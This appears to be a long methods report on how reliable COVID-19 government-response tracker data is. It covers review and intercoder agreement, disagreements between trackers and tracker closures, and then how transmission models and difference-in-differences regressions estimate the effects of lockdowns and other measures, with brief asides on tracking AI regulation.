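A Stringency Index of 44.0 combines nine codes, and each code records one volunteer's reading of a government order. Another volunteer might have read the same order differently. Tracker teams and outside researchers tested for this in three ways:

- A second person reviewed an entry with the original code in view.
- Two people coded the same policy without seeing each other's answer.
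- Researchers compared what different trackers had recorded about the same country.

A review catches typos and misread sources, but a reviewer who can see the first answer may accept it too easily. Independent coding is a better test of whether the codebook is clear. Comparing trackers also exposes differences in definitions, which a team checking its own work will not notice.

### What reviewers changed

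Of the Oxford tracker's more than 8 million data points, a second person reviewed 66.04 percent, and reviewers changed 18.35 percent, according to Hale and colleagues. If both figures are shares of the whole dataset, as the wording suggests, reviewers changed more than a quarter of the data points they looked at. The rate varied widely between parts of the data:

| Part of the data | Reviewed (%) | Changed in review (%) | Changed, as a share of those reviewed (%) |
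|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 63.05 | 11.14 | 17.7 |
| US states | 78.40 | 29.74 | 37.9 |
| Brazilian states and cities | 60.52 | 23.65 | 39.1 |
| Chinese provinces | 100 | 27.87 | 27.9 |
| UK nations | 100 | 26.52 | 26.5 |
| All data | 66.04 | 18.35 | 27.8 |

The rows for China and the United Kingdom are the most informative because reviewers checked every entry for those countries, and they still changed more than a quarter. Elsewhere, reviewers gave priority to entries that someone had flagged as doubtful, which probably raised the rate of changes.

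The team also edited old entries when it revised the codebook, so not every change corrected a mistake. The figures count each day separately, so one misjudged closure could produce dozens of wrong data points. If reviewers had checked the remaining third and changed it at the same rate as the rest, another 9 percent or so of all data points would be different. The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers checked the doubtful entries first.

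Earlier publications gave a more favorable picture. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) states that "every data point is reviewed by a second coder". Yet its methods section reports that the team had reviewed or changed 319,840 of 1.2 million data points from June to December 2020, or about 27 percent. Another study by the Oxford team, *Government responses and COVID-19 deaths*, states that at least two data collectors independently verified each data point. Both claims of complete checking seem to describe the procedure the team intended.

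The 2021 article also cites as evidence of accuracy that 84.79 percent of data points had never been changed. That figure includes all the entries nobody had checked, so it is a poor guide to how many were right.

### Two people coding the same policy

When two Oxford volunteers independently coded the same policy, they chose the same code 66.54 percent of the time. Hale and colleagues calculated this figure from two samples. For the smaller one, they commissioned 628 duplicate codes. Each time, they assigned a volunteer a random combination of place, indicator and date, collected the answer through a separate form, and compared it with the code another volunteer had entered in the normal way.

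The larger sample came about by accident. The data entry system had slots that the project did not use. For US states, for example, the team collected the WIDE version of the codes, but the system also had a slot for the GOV version, which leaves out cities and counties. Volunteers sometimes entered codes in one of these unused slots, where hardly anyone could see them, and another volunteer usually coded the same days again in the next round. The team found 29,088 of these misplaced entries and compared them with the codes in the correct slots.

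Misplaced entries make up 98 percent of the combined sample, so the result mainly describes states and cities, coded by volunteers who had already made one mistake. Some may also have misunderstood the task. A volunteer who thought only the state government's orders counted would leave out a strict city order that a colleague included. Agreement on national policies could have been higher, but Hale and colleagues give no separate figure.

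The 66.54 percent is raw agreement, so it makes no allowance for matches that would happen by luck. Suppose two coders ignore the sources and each enter 0 for a random 80 percent of cases and 1 for the rest. They will still agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

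A kappa of 0 means that the coders did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed.

Correcting for chance can lower measured agreement considerably. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions to combat COVID-19 in the Americas* (Touchton, Knaul and colleagues, 2023) describes a tracker of eight Latin American countries whose coders lived in the countries they covered. Two members of the team regularly recoded randomly chosen entries without seeing the original codes. They agreed with the first coder 93.7 percent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.75. From these two figures, chance agreement works out to about 75 percent, probably because policies often stayed the same for weeks and coders used a few codes most of the time.

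Oxford's kappa depends on how often coders used each code, which Hale and colleagues do not report. If coders had used four codes equally often, chance agreement would be 25 percent and kappa about 0.55, which is moderate. If they had used one code for most entries, kappa could be close to zero. But raw agreement is too harsh on near misses, because it treats a 2 against a 3 the same as a 0 against a 3. It is safest for users not to base a conclusion on one state's code for one day.

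CoronaNet's team had three people independently code a tenth of its sources and accepted an entry if at least two of them agreed. In preliminary results, agreement on the type of policy was around 80 percent. It was lower for health testing and health monitoring, probably because the team had changed its categories during the project. The 80 percent figure doesn't measure agreement on other details, such as dates.

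### Different trackers, different dates

Shen, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring non-pharmaceutical public health interventions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared trackers on border restrictions, which all of them recorded and which are easier to define than lockdowns. They looked up the earliest restriction that each of five trackers listed for Morocco, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Two trackers gave the same date and the same target in only two cases, New Zealand's ban on travelers from China and South Korea's ban on travelers from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began. Four countries picked for convenience are too few to give an error rate, but Shen and colleagues suspected that trackers would disagree even more on vaguer measures.

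They put much of the blame on the sources. A volunteer who found only the updated version of a government page might record an old rule as new. *Crowdsourcing County-Level Data on Early COVID-19 Policy Interventions in the United States* (2021) found similar mistakes among crowd workers who looked up the dates of county orders. Some entered the publication date of a news article, some typed the wrong month and some picked a later order. The form could have prevented many of the worst errors by rejecting dates outside a plausible range.

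Trackers also differed in how much government activity they recorded. For Germany, CoronaNet had 26 records of external border restrictions over several months, while HIT-COVID, a tracker from Johns Hopkins University, had three, all from one day. For Kenya, CoronaNet had five and HIT-COVID had 28. A researcher who measured activity by counting records would rank Germany well above Kenya using CoronaNet and well below it using HIT-COVID.

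Even when the definitions looked similar, the dates could differ. *Comparison of the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker and the ECDC-JRC Response* (Heemskerk, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares Oxford's data with a European Union database of measures in 30 countries. The researchers wanted to study how pandemic measures had affected another respiratory virus, RSV. They matched five measures as closely as they could: workplace measures, limits on gatherings, closures of public spaces, closures of schools, and masks. The start and end dates differed for all five. In Denmark, for example, both databases have limits on gatherings from about March 2020 to August 2021, but the European one has gaps of several weeks with no limit.

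Definitions may account for some of the disagreement. The Oxford measure included any limit of 100 people or fewer, while the European one included complete bans and limits of between 31 and 100 people. A limit of ten people fits the first definition but not the second. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions in response to the COVID-19 pandemic in 30 European countries* reports that the European team's reviewers had cross-checked all new entries, so more thorough reviewing would not have removed the differences. Neither database was consistently stricter, and Heemskerk and colleagues could not say which was better. They advise researchers to run their analyses on both.

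Some researchers collected their own data instead. For *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, they first tried several public datasets but found that they were incomplete and had some wrong dates. Two people then researched each country separately, taking about an hour and a half each. They checked their entries against two public datasets, including Oxford's, and went back to the original sources wherever these conflicted. Paid contractors entered all the data again. A later study of Europe's second wave, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19 in Europe*, added a check for countries with traffic-light systems, where a region's color determined its rules. The researchers used local government websites and news reports to check whether each region had applied the rules for its color. Researchers could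 check the data this carefully because both studies covered far fewer countries and measures than a global tracker.

### Merging eight datasets

The CoronaNet team tried to resolve the differences one record at a time. It set out to merge seven other datasets into its own, for policies made before 21 September 2021. The seven included Oxford's dataset, HIT-COVID, COVID AMP and data from ACAPS, a humanitarian analysis group in Geneva. Software removed irrelevant records and obvious duplicates, leaving 150,052 outside records, which more than 500 research assistants helped check by hand.

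Differences in terms and categories made the trackers hard to compare from the start. Oxford and CoronaNet meant different things by "internal movement", and the Canadian dataset had a single category for domestic and foreign travel restrictions. Coding was inconsistent even within one dataset. ACAPS had a category for curfews, but its coders also filed them under at least eight others, including "state of emergency" and "military deployment".

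ACAPS and HIT-COVID also had not recorded end dates systematically. Oxford's data seemed to lack only about 3 percent of end dates, but when assistants tried to trace individual policies, they found nearly 40 percent missing. This is probably because the daily format doesn't show when a measure ends if an equally strict one replaces it, as when a travel ban switches from one country to another.

The assistants also needed the original sources. For about 10 percent of the outside records they assessed, the link was dead and they found no other evidence. For nearly 5 percent, the link was dead but they found the information elsewhere. Another 3 percent had no link.

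Software was little help in identifying records of the same policy. The team used it to match outside records to its own by place, start date, level of government and source link. A hand check of 100 sampled matches found only 14 correct. The team had expected some errors in every dataset, but this result shows that two trackers seldom described the same order in the same way.

By the time the project's results appeared in 2024, assistants had compared nearly 80,000 outside records with CoronaNet's. About 83 percent were missing from CoronaNet, which suggests large gaps even in the largest event dataset, though fewer than half of the missing records were usable. The rest were duplicates, had no recoverable source or did not count as policies under CoronaNet's rules.

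The team gave up on merging CCCSL, the detailed tracker from Vienna, partly because of complexity. Even CCCSL's own staff, who led the work of matching its categories to CoronaNet's, could not match them accurately. CCCSL also had only about 11,000 records.

### When the money ran out

Merging was partly a way to save trackers' work, because many had already closed. In a survey of trackers up to November 2021, Cheng and colleagues found that projects had received only 16 percent of the funding they needed, and that the number still collecting data had fallen by 65 percent. Of the 24 projects on their wider list, 13 were inactive by July 2022. ACAPS made its last update in December 2020, CCCSL in January 2021 and HIT-COVID in May 2021. Nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, so grants were often short. Volunteers also tired of the work, as Shen and colleagues had warned they might.

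The policies stayed in force after the trackers closed. If a tracker recorded a curfew in November 2020 without an end date and closed in December, a later reader cannot tell whether the curfew lasted three weeks or a year.

The gaps were also uneven. Funders were mostly interested in rich countries and national policies, and only one project in the trackers' network had its main team in the Global South. Some governments with few resources announced rules by radio or town crier, so coders in Europe could not find them online.

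Oxford's tracker was an exception and ran to the end of 2022. The Blavatnik School of Government, where it was based, said the team would keep analyzing the data. A tracker of AI rules would need funding for longer than most of these projects had, since the last of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not take effect until August 2028.

### How coding errors distort an estimate

Errors in the codes carry over into any estimate of what a policy achieved. Many such estimates use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome where a rule was adopted with the change where it was not. If some places are in the wrong group, the comparison is off. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) derives by how much:

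estimated effect = true effect × (a − b) + difference in trends

- a is the share of places coded as having the rule that really had it.
- b is the share of places coded as not having the rule that had it after all.
- The difference in trends is the gap that would have opened between the two coded groups even without the rule.

With perfect coding, a is 1 and b is 0. Suppose a rule really prevented 20 infections per 100,000 people, but a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. If the trends are the same, the estimate will be 20 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 16. Statisticians call this shrinkage toward zero "attenuation."

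Attenuation at least understates the effect, but the difference in trends can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, coders might overlook rules in poor regions that publish little online. If infections were rising faster there for other reasons, the group coded as having no rule would do badly, and the rule would seem more effective than it was.

Wrong dates can also make a rule's effect look smaller than it is. When places adopt a rule at different times, analysts often compare the periods just before and just after adoption. If a coder dates the rule a week late, the "before" week already contains some of its effect. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) shows that this attenuates the estimate in a simple case. If a quarter of the places that seem to start this week really started last week, the estimate captures only three-quarters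 of the effect.

If a tracker records a measure's date too late, researchers can also credit its effects to another measure. Governments adopted so many measures close together in March 2020 that a four-day error could make a school closure appear to come after a ban on gatherings when it came before.

Sometimes a policy has no single right date. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) lists uncertainty about when a reform passed or took effect as a common source of error. An analyst dating a chatbot law would have to choose between the day the governor signed it and the day it took effect, and companies may change their products in between.

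Intercoder agreement measures how often coders match each other, not how often they are right, so it cannot be used to find a and b. Two coders who rely on the same mistaken news article will agree and both be wrong. Finding a and b requires checking a sample of codes against the original orders, which is another reason to archive those orders.

Without an audit, analysts can still change the data and check whether their results hold. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020) tested models of pandemic measures this way, varying both the input data and the models' assumptions. It urges caution with the models' results and argues that estimates that vary widely under plausible assumptions cannot inform policy.

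## Estimating effects with models of how infection spreads

Even a perfect record of when each country closed its schools would not show what the closures achieved. Researchers had to relate the dates to the course of the epidemic, and one way to do that is to model how the virus spreads from person to person. The models described here estimate the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), measures against infection other than drugs or vaccines, such as limits on gatherings. They measure these effects as changes in the reproduction number (Rt), the average number of people whom one infected person infects at a given time. An epidemic grows when Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

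The model that attracted the most attention in 2020 came from Imperial College London. *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) explains how the model works, using a version that covers 14 European countries.

### From deaths back to infections

Nobody could count infections directly in the spring of 2020. Many infected people never got a test, and the share who did varied between places and over time (Stoto, Woolverton and colleagues, 2022, *COVID-19 data are messy*). The Imperial team used deaths instead of confirmed cases. They left out a country's deaths until it had recorded ten, because the earliest victims may have caught the virus abroad.

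The model connects deaths with infections like this:

deaths on day t = IFR × sum over all earlier days of (infections on that day × share of fatal infections that end in death after exactly that many days)

The infection fatality ratio (IFR) is the share of infected people who die. If it is 0.6 percent, 60 deaths correspond to 10,000 infections. Flaxman and colleagues assumed an average of 5.1 days from infection to symptoms and 17.8 days from symptoms to death, or about 23 days in all. Under their assumptions, the total time varies with a standard deviation of about nine days, so roughly two-thirds of the infections behind one day's deaths occurred between two and four and a half weeks earlier.

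Infections in turn produce more infections:

new infections on day t = S × Rt × weighted sum of infections on earlier days

S is the share of the population that has not yet had the virus. The weights reflect how long after catching the virus people pass it on, which the team put at 6.5 days on average. If everyone instead passed it on after exactly five days and S stayed close to 1, then with an Rt of 3, 1,000 infections today would lead to 3,000 new ones in five days and 9,000 in ten.

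The computer tries many possible values of Rt, calculates the deaths that each would have caused, and gives more weight to the values that come close to the recorded deaths. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. The prior for the 14-country version gave each measure a 48 percent chance of not reducing Rt at all.

### What a measure does to Rt

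The policy data enter the model through one more equation:

Rt = R0 × exp(−(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …))

- R0 is the country's reproduction number before any measures.
- Each x is 1 on days when a particular measure is in force and 0 on other days.
- Each α is the strength of that measure, which the model has to estimate.

A measure multiplies Rt by exp(−α) while it is in force. An α of 0.51, for example, multiplies Rt by 0.6, a 40 percent cut.

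Suppose that R0 is 3, a ban on public events cuts Rt by 40 percent and closing schools cuts it by 20 percent. With both in force, Rt is 3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44. Together the two measures cut Rt by 52 percent rather than 60, because closing schools reduces only the transmission that remains after the ban. The epidemic is still growing, and a third measure would have to cut the remaining Rt by 31 percent to stop the growth.

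A model can add the effects instead of multiplying them, so that each measure removes a fixed share of the original transmission. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* tried both approaches. If the effects are added, the same two measures would leave Rt at 1.2.

The basic model assumes that a measure has the same effect in every country, regardless of which other measures are in force, and that the full effect arrives on the first day. Flaxman and colleagues state that they treat changes in Rt as an immediate response to government measures rather than to gradual changes in behavior. Only government measures can lower Rt in the equation.

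### Eleven countries and one lockdown

The team's main results, published in *Nature* in 2020, covered 11 European countries, including the United Kingdom, Sweden, Denmark and Norway. According to *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*, the researchers derived Rt from reported deaths up to 4 May 2020, when governments were starting to lift their lockdowns. They estimated the effects of five measures: isolating when ill, encouraging social distancing, banning public events, closing schools and lockdown.

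They concluded that lockdown had cut Rt by 81 percent (range 75 to 87 percent) and that all the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million). According to *The coronavirus response*, an article on the influence of models on pandemic policy, readers had opened the paper 250,000 times by June 2020. The article also reports that the Belgian state used the paper in a legal case to defend its policy, arguing that the measures had saved 120,000 lives in Belgium.

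The figure of 3.1 million comes from comparing the deaths that occurred with those in a hypothetical epidemic where transmission continued at its initial rate. That is a strong assumption, because it means people would have kept meeting as usual while hospitals filled up. If they would have been more careful anyway, the measures prevented fewer deaths than estimated.

The team also reported that the separate effects of the four measures other than lockdown were not identifiable, meaning that the data could not single out one value for each. Governments had introduced the measures so close together that many combinations of values fitted the death counts about equally well.

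### Why measures taken together cannot be separated

Suppose that every country in the earlier example banned events and closed schools on the same day, and that Rt fell from 3 to 1.44. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| Cut from banning events | Cut from closing schools | Rt with both in force |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44 |
| 20% | 40% | 3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.44 |
| 52% | 0% | 3 × 0.48 × 1 = 1.44 |
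| 60% | −20% (an increase) | 3 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.44 |

Adding more countries doesn't help if they all did the same thing, but a single country that banned events and kept its schools open would help a great deal. If its Rt fell to 1.8, the ban would account for a 40 percent cut and school closures for the remaining 20.

In reality, governments usually took the two steps some days apart, but a short gap does little to separate their effects in death data. Deaths from one day's infections are spread over several weeks, so the effects of two measures introduced four days apart overlap almost completely.

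Such short gaps were normal in March 2020. Hale and colleagues found that most of the 183 countries they compared moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks in the middle of the month. Most European countries closed their schools between 11 and 20 March (Klimek-Tulwin and Tulwin, 2020, *Early school closures can reduce the first-wave of the COVID-19 pandemic development*). Countries also tended to adopt measures in much the same order. Most tightened their rules rapidly before their tenth death, which suggests that governments were reacting to each other as well as to their own outbreaks. Hale and colleagues conclude that this clustering makes it difficult to analyze individual policies in this period.

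The EU's AI Act has produced a similar cluster, because enforcement and the disclosure duty for chatbots both began on 2 August 2026 in every member state. If chatbot providers changed their products that month, comparing EU countries could not show which step prompted the change.

### The Swedish exception

Later in 2020, *Nature* published a critique of the Imperial paper by researchers who had rerun the team's code. They accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus, but argued that the data could not isolate the effect of lockdown either.

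Their case rested on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries that never had a lockdown. Swedish deaths fell anyway, so the model had to attribute the fall to something else, which it could do because the published version gave the last measure introduced in each country an extra, country-specific effect. (In the 14-country version, lockdown had the extra effect.) As a result, the ban on public events appeared to cut Rt by 71 percent in Sweden and by less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. It is hard to believe that banning events worked almost as well as a lockdown in Sweden but had almost no effect in Denmark and Norway.

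The critics suggested that the model attributed most of the fall in Rt to whichever measure came last, which in most countries was lockdown. To test this, they changed which Swedish measure counted as the last one, and each time the model attributed most of the fall to the new last measure.

These changes were reasonable coding decisions. Sweden moved high schools and universities online but kept elementary schools and preschools open, so coders could disagree about whether it had closed schools. It banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could be coded as the start of the ban on public events. An early version of the Imperial data used the first date and a later one used the second. A coding choice therefore determined which policy seemed to have stopped the Swedish epidemic.

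Flaxman and colleagues replied in the same journal. They had already conceded in their paper that the data could not separate the effects of the other four measures, so the disagreement was about whether the effect of lockdown could be isolated. The Swedish result is good evidence that it could not, at least with data from 11 countries, only one of which had no lockdown.

### Changing the model

Other researchers used the same data but changed the model's assumptions. In the Imperial model, Rt can change only on days when a government introduced a measure. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, let Rt follow a smooth curve instead. This model suggested that infections in the United Kingdom that later proved fatal were already falling before the full lockdown began on 24 March 2020. A simpler method that does not model transmission gave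 the same result, and also suggested that the decline in Sweden began only a day or two after that in the UK.

Wood takes this as a sign that the milder British measures did more than the Imperial paper implied. His dates are uncertain, though, partly because a smooth curve spreads a sudden drop over the days around it and so can make a decline seem to start too early. Wood examines this possible bias. The dates also depend on how long fatal infections last. The Imperial team's average of 17.8 days from symptoms to death came from 24 patients in Wuhan, while two other small studies found about 20 days. Using the longer figure moves the estimated peak of infections about two days earlier, which matters because the question is whether the peak came before or after lockdown began.

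Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust*, compared three models on data from the original 11 countries and three others:

| What can change Rt | Result for lockdown |
|---|---|
| Government measures only (the Imperial model for Europe) | The most effective measure in the original 11 countries |
| People's movements only (the Imperial model for US states) | Little or no benefit, because Rt was usually very low when lockdown began |
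| Both measures and movements | No consistent effect, while banning public events helped |

The model based only on movements fitted the data best. Chin and colleagues conclude that estimates of lockdown's impact are uncertain and depend heavily on which model is used.

That does not show that lockdowns achieved nothing. A lockdown works largely by keeping people at home, so adding it to a model that already includes people's movements explains little more. A good fit to the death counts also does not show why people stayed at home. Stoto and colleagues recommend using movement data to check the chain of causes instead. If people began to stay at home when the order took effect, and transmission fell as they did, it is more plausible that the order was responsible.

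### Forty-one countries

When measures are introduced together, the obvious way to separate their effects is to study more places where they were not. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, which Jan Brauner and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2020, covers 41 countries, 34 of them European, from 22 January to 30 May 2020. The researchers built their own policy dataset and counted a measure only if it was mandatory and reached at least three-quarters of a country's population, whereas an order in a single region could raise a country's code in Oxford's data. They used confirmed cases as well as deaths, which added data, and ended each country's record when the country first lifted a measure.

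Their equation for Rt has the same form as the Imperial team's, but it allows the effect of every measure to vary between countries. They obtained these results:

| Measure | Estimated cut in Rt | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people or fewer | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people or fewer | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people or fewer | 42% | 17 to 60% |
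| Some high-risk businesses closed, such as bars and gyms | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities both closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, in addition to all the others | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The intervals include differences between countries, so they show roughly how much a measure's effect might vary from one country to the next and are wider than a margin of error for the average effect would be. The estimates for gatherings and businesses are cumulative, so the 42 percent for the strictest limit includes the effect of the looser ones.

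The researchers could separate the effects of most measures because, for any two of them, there were on average 504 country-days when one was in force without the other. For gathering limits of 1,000 and 100 people, there were only 148. They could not separate the effects of closing schools and closing universities, because only Iceland and Sweden had closed universities without closing schools.

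The 13 percent for stay-at-home orders and the Imperial team's 81 percent for lockdown measure different things. Brauner's team estimated how much an order added once a country had already closed schools and businesses and banned gatherings. According to Brauner and colleagues, the Imperial estimate included the effects of several of those measures.

All the measures together cut Rt by 77 percent, with an interval of 67 to 85 percent. That interval is narrower than the one for any single measure, partly because when measures often occur together, their joint effect can be estimated more precisely than their separate effects. Some more recent work has focused on the joint effect from the start. For example, *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of whole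 sets of measures over time.

Brauner's team concluded that some countries could probably have brought Rt below 1 without a stay-at-home order. With their average R0 of 3.3, closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people would reduce Rt to 0.97 (3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58). If any one of these measures had worked slightly less well than average, infections would have kept growing.

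### How far the results survived testing

The team repeated the analysis under 206 conditions, such as leaving out one country or assuming a longer delay between infection and death. Closing schools and universities cut Rt by more than 35 percent in 96 percent of these tests. Stay-at-home orders cut it by less than 17.5 percent in 96 percent of them. The estimate for limiting gatherings to 1,000 people varied most, probably because the effect of that limit was hard to separate from the effect of the 100-person limit.

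The same team had earlier compared eight models, including a version of the Imperial one, under more than 600 conditions in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* Some of the models, though not the Imperial one, allowed transmission to vary randomly from day to day. This variation could account for changes that the policy data did not explain, so the models were less likely to attribute those changes to a measure. They predicted the epidemic better than the others in six countries that the researchers had held back, and their estimates changed less when the researchers left out one of the measures.

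A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that published this comparison, thought the main danger was that a country's circumstances might influence both which measures it adopted and how the virus spread there. The reviewer wrote that the paper did not test for this. The published version does include two checks for hidden influences. The researchers removed each measure from the data in turn to see whether the model would attribute its effect to the others, and they added measures from the Oxford tracker that their own data lacked. The main findings held up, but the paper concludes that nobody should treat the estimated effects as causal.

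That caution seems right. Removing a ban on gatherings from a model only tests the effect of omitting one measure that partly overlaps with the rest. Public alarm may have overlapped much more closely with the whole package of measures, and this kind of test can't rule that out.

The tests also cannot show whether the results hold in situations outside the data. The same paper shows mathematically that each estimate averages a measure's additional effect over the places and days when it was in force. Governments required masks only when several other measures were already in place, so the small estimated effect of mask mandates applies to people who were already avoiding each other. It is weak evidence about masks in a country with everything open.

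The results also don't show what happens when a government lifts a measure, because schools that reopened often did so with smaller classes and other precautions. Later waves provided some of the missing variation. By the end of 2020, about 80 percent of countries had relaxed their workplace rules at some point, and 40 percent of all countries had then tightened them again, according to Hale and colleagues. The follow-up study by Brauner's team, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19 in Europe*, used this period to estimate the effect of night curfews, which had been studied little before. It estimated that curfews reduced transmission by 13 percent, with a range of 6 to 20 percent.

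### What people did without being told

Many people stopped going to restaurants or began working from home before any order required it. In the Imperial model, Rt can change only when a measure starts, so any change in behavior around that time counts as an effect of the measure. Models that allow random variation in transmission can account for voluntary changes unrelated to the timing of measures, but not for changes that coincide with them.

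Suppose a ban on public events cuts Rt by 20 percent, and in the same week frightening news makes people cautious enough to cut it by another 25 percent. Rt falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of its earlier value. Since the data list only the ban, the model estimates that the ban cut Rt by 40 percent, twice its real effect.

Sometimes the measure itself causes the alarm. Brauner and colleagues note that closing schools may have shown the public how serious the situation was, and that their method can't separate the effect of this warning from the effect of preventing infections in classrooms. Any such warning was a real effect of the closures in March 2020, but a government that closed its schools a second time might not have had the same effect.

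*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three kinds of method to data from the United States to gauge the size of the problem. Methods that did not explicitly compare places with and without a measure tended to overestimate its effect, because people were changing their behavior at the same time. Comparing American states with each other generally gave smaller estimates.

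## Estimating effects by comparing places over time

Transmission models start from a theory of how a virus spreads. Many economists and public health researchers instead compared places directly. If infections grew more slowly where a government had acted than where it had not, the policy might have caused the difference.

### A comparison with four numbers

The basic method, difference-in-differences, needs only four numbers. In this invented example, State A bans indoor dining and its neighbor, State B, does not:

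| | Weekly cases before the ban | Weekly cases three weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (ban) | 200 | 600 | +400 (3 times as many) |
| State B (no ban) | 100 | 400 | +300 (4 times as many) |

The method subtracts one change from the other:

estimated effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The result is 400 − 300 = 100, so the ban appears to have caused 100 extra cases a week. But infections multiply, so it is fairer to compare proportional growth. If cases had quadrupled in State A as they did in State B, State A would have had 800 a week instead of 600, so the ban seems to have prevented a quarter of those cases. Researchers get this answer by using the logarithms of the case counts in the same formula, which gives (ln 600 − ln 200) − (ln 400 − ln 100) = −0.29. This corresponds to a cut of 25 percent.

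The comparison removes some differences between the states. Laboratories in State A may detect only half the share of infections that laboratories in State B do, but if State A's share stays the same, its recorded cases still grow at the true rate. Bad weather or frightening national news also cancels out if it affects both states equally.

The estimate is right only if, without the ban, State A's cases would have grown as fast as State B's. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the ban, but they can check whether cases in the two states grew at the same rate before it.

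With many places and dates, researchers use a panel regression:

log of cases = place effect + date effect + β × rule + error

- The place effect is a separate number for each place, which absorbs whatever stays the same there.
- The date effect is a separate number for each date, which absorbs whatever changes everywhere at once.
- The rule is 1 where and when it is in force and 0 otherwise.
- β is the estimated effect of the rule.
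- The error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

With two places and two dates, β equals the difference-in-differences. If governments took several measures, each measure gets its own β. Researchers can also replace the 0 or 1 with a tracker's score, such as the Stringency Index, but they then usually assume that ten extra points have the same effect anywhere on the scale.

### Half a billion infections

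Solomon Hsiang and colleagues published one of the most prominent regression studies in *Nature* in 2020. They collected 1,717 policies that national, regional and local governments had introduced in China, South Korea, Italy, Iran, France and the United States. They measured how fast confirmed cases grew each day in each region up to 6 April 2020, according to Johns Hopkins' *The effect of large-scale anti-contagion policies on the COVID-19 pandemic*, an independent review of the study. The regression gave every region its own starting growth rate, to allow for places where the virus always spread faster.

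Before countries adopted any policies, cases grew by about 40 percent a day, enough to turn 100 cases into roughly 11,000 in two weeks. The researchers estimated that each country's combined policies reduced the growth rate by between 16 percent (in France) and 49 percent (in South Korea). They concluded that the policies had prevented or delayed about 60 million confirmed cases in the six countries, or roughly half a billion infections including undetected ones.

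The results for single policies were much weaker. Of the 29 studied, 22 appeared to slow the epidemic, but for many of them the margin of error included no effect. Johns Hopkins called the study one of the most thorough and credible of its kind, but concluded that it did little to show which policies were most useful.

The estimate of infections prevented, like the Imperial team's figure for deaths, assumes that the virus would have kept spreading at its initial rate, in this case until it began to run out of people to infect. Both estimates leave out any caution people would have shown on their own.

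### Four methods on one tracker

Haug, Geyrhofer and Londei (2020), with six co-authors, tried to rank individual measures. They used the detailed CCCSL tracker from Vienna for March and April 2020, and kept only measures that at least five countries or US states had adopted. That left 4,780 measures in 46 categories. They then estimated how much each category had changed the reproduction number, using four methods:

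- **Matched comparison.** They compared places that had adopted a measure with places at a similar stage of the epidemic that had not, and adjusted for differences such as population density and the number of other measures.
- **Lasso regression.** This kind of regression drops any measure that adds little to the fit.
- **Random forest.** This method combines many decision trees to predict Rt. The researchers scrambled the data on one measure at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.
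- **Transformer.** They trained a neural network, of the type used in language models, to predict Rt, and simulated epidemics with and without each measure.

Six categories had a significant effect in all four methods. The random forest measures importance instead of a change in Rt, so only the other three give comparable figures:

| Measure | Matched comparison | Lasso | Transformer | Overall score (%) |
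|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling small gatherings | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.33 | 83 |
| Closing schools and universities | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.15 | 73 |
| Border restrictions | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 56 |
| More protective equipment | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 51 |
| Limits on individual movement | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 42 |
| National lockdown | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 25 |

A measure would score 100 percent if every method ranked it first. The small gatherings category also includes closing shops and restaurants and requiring people to work from home.

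The methods agreed more on which measures mattered than on how large their effects were. For example, the estimated effect of a national lockdown was about 17 times as large in the matched comparison as in the transformer (0.14 against 0.008 before rounding). Haug and colleagues attribute the small effect of lockdowns to most countries having already adopted parts of one, such as closing schools and shops. Their figures therefore describe what a lockdown added to earlier measures and do not rule out that an early lockdown would have worked well.

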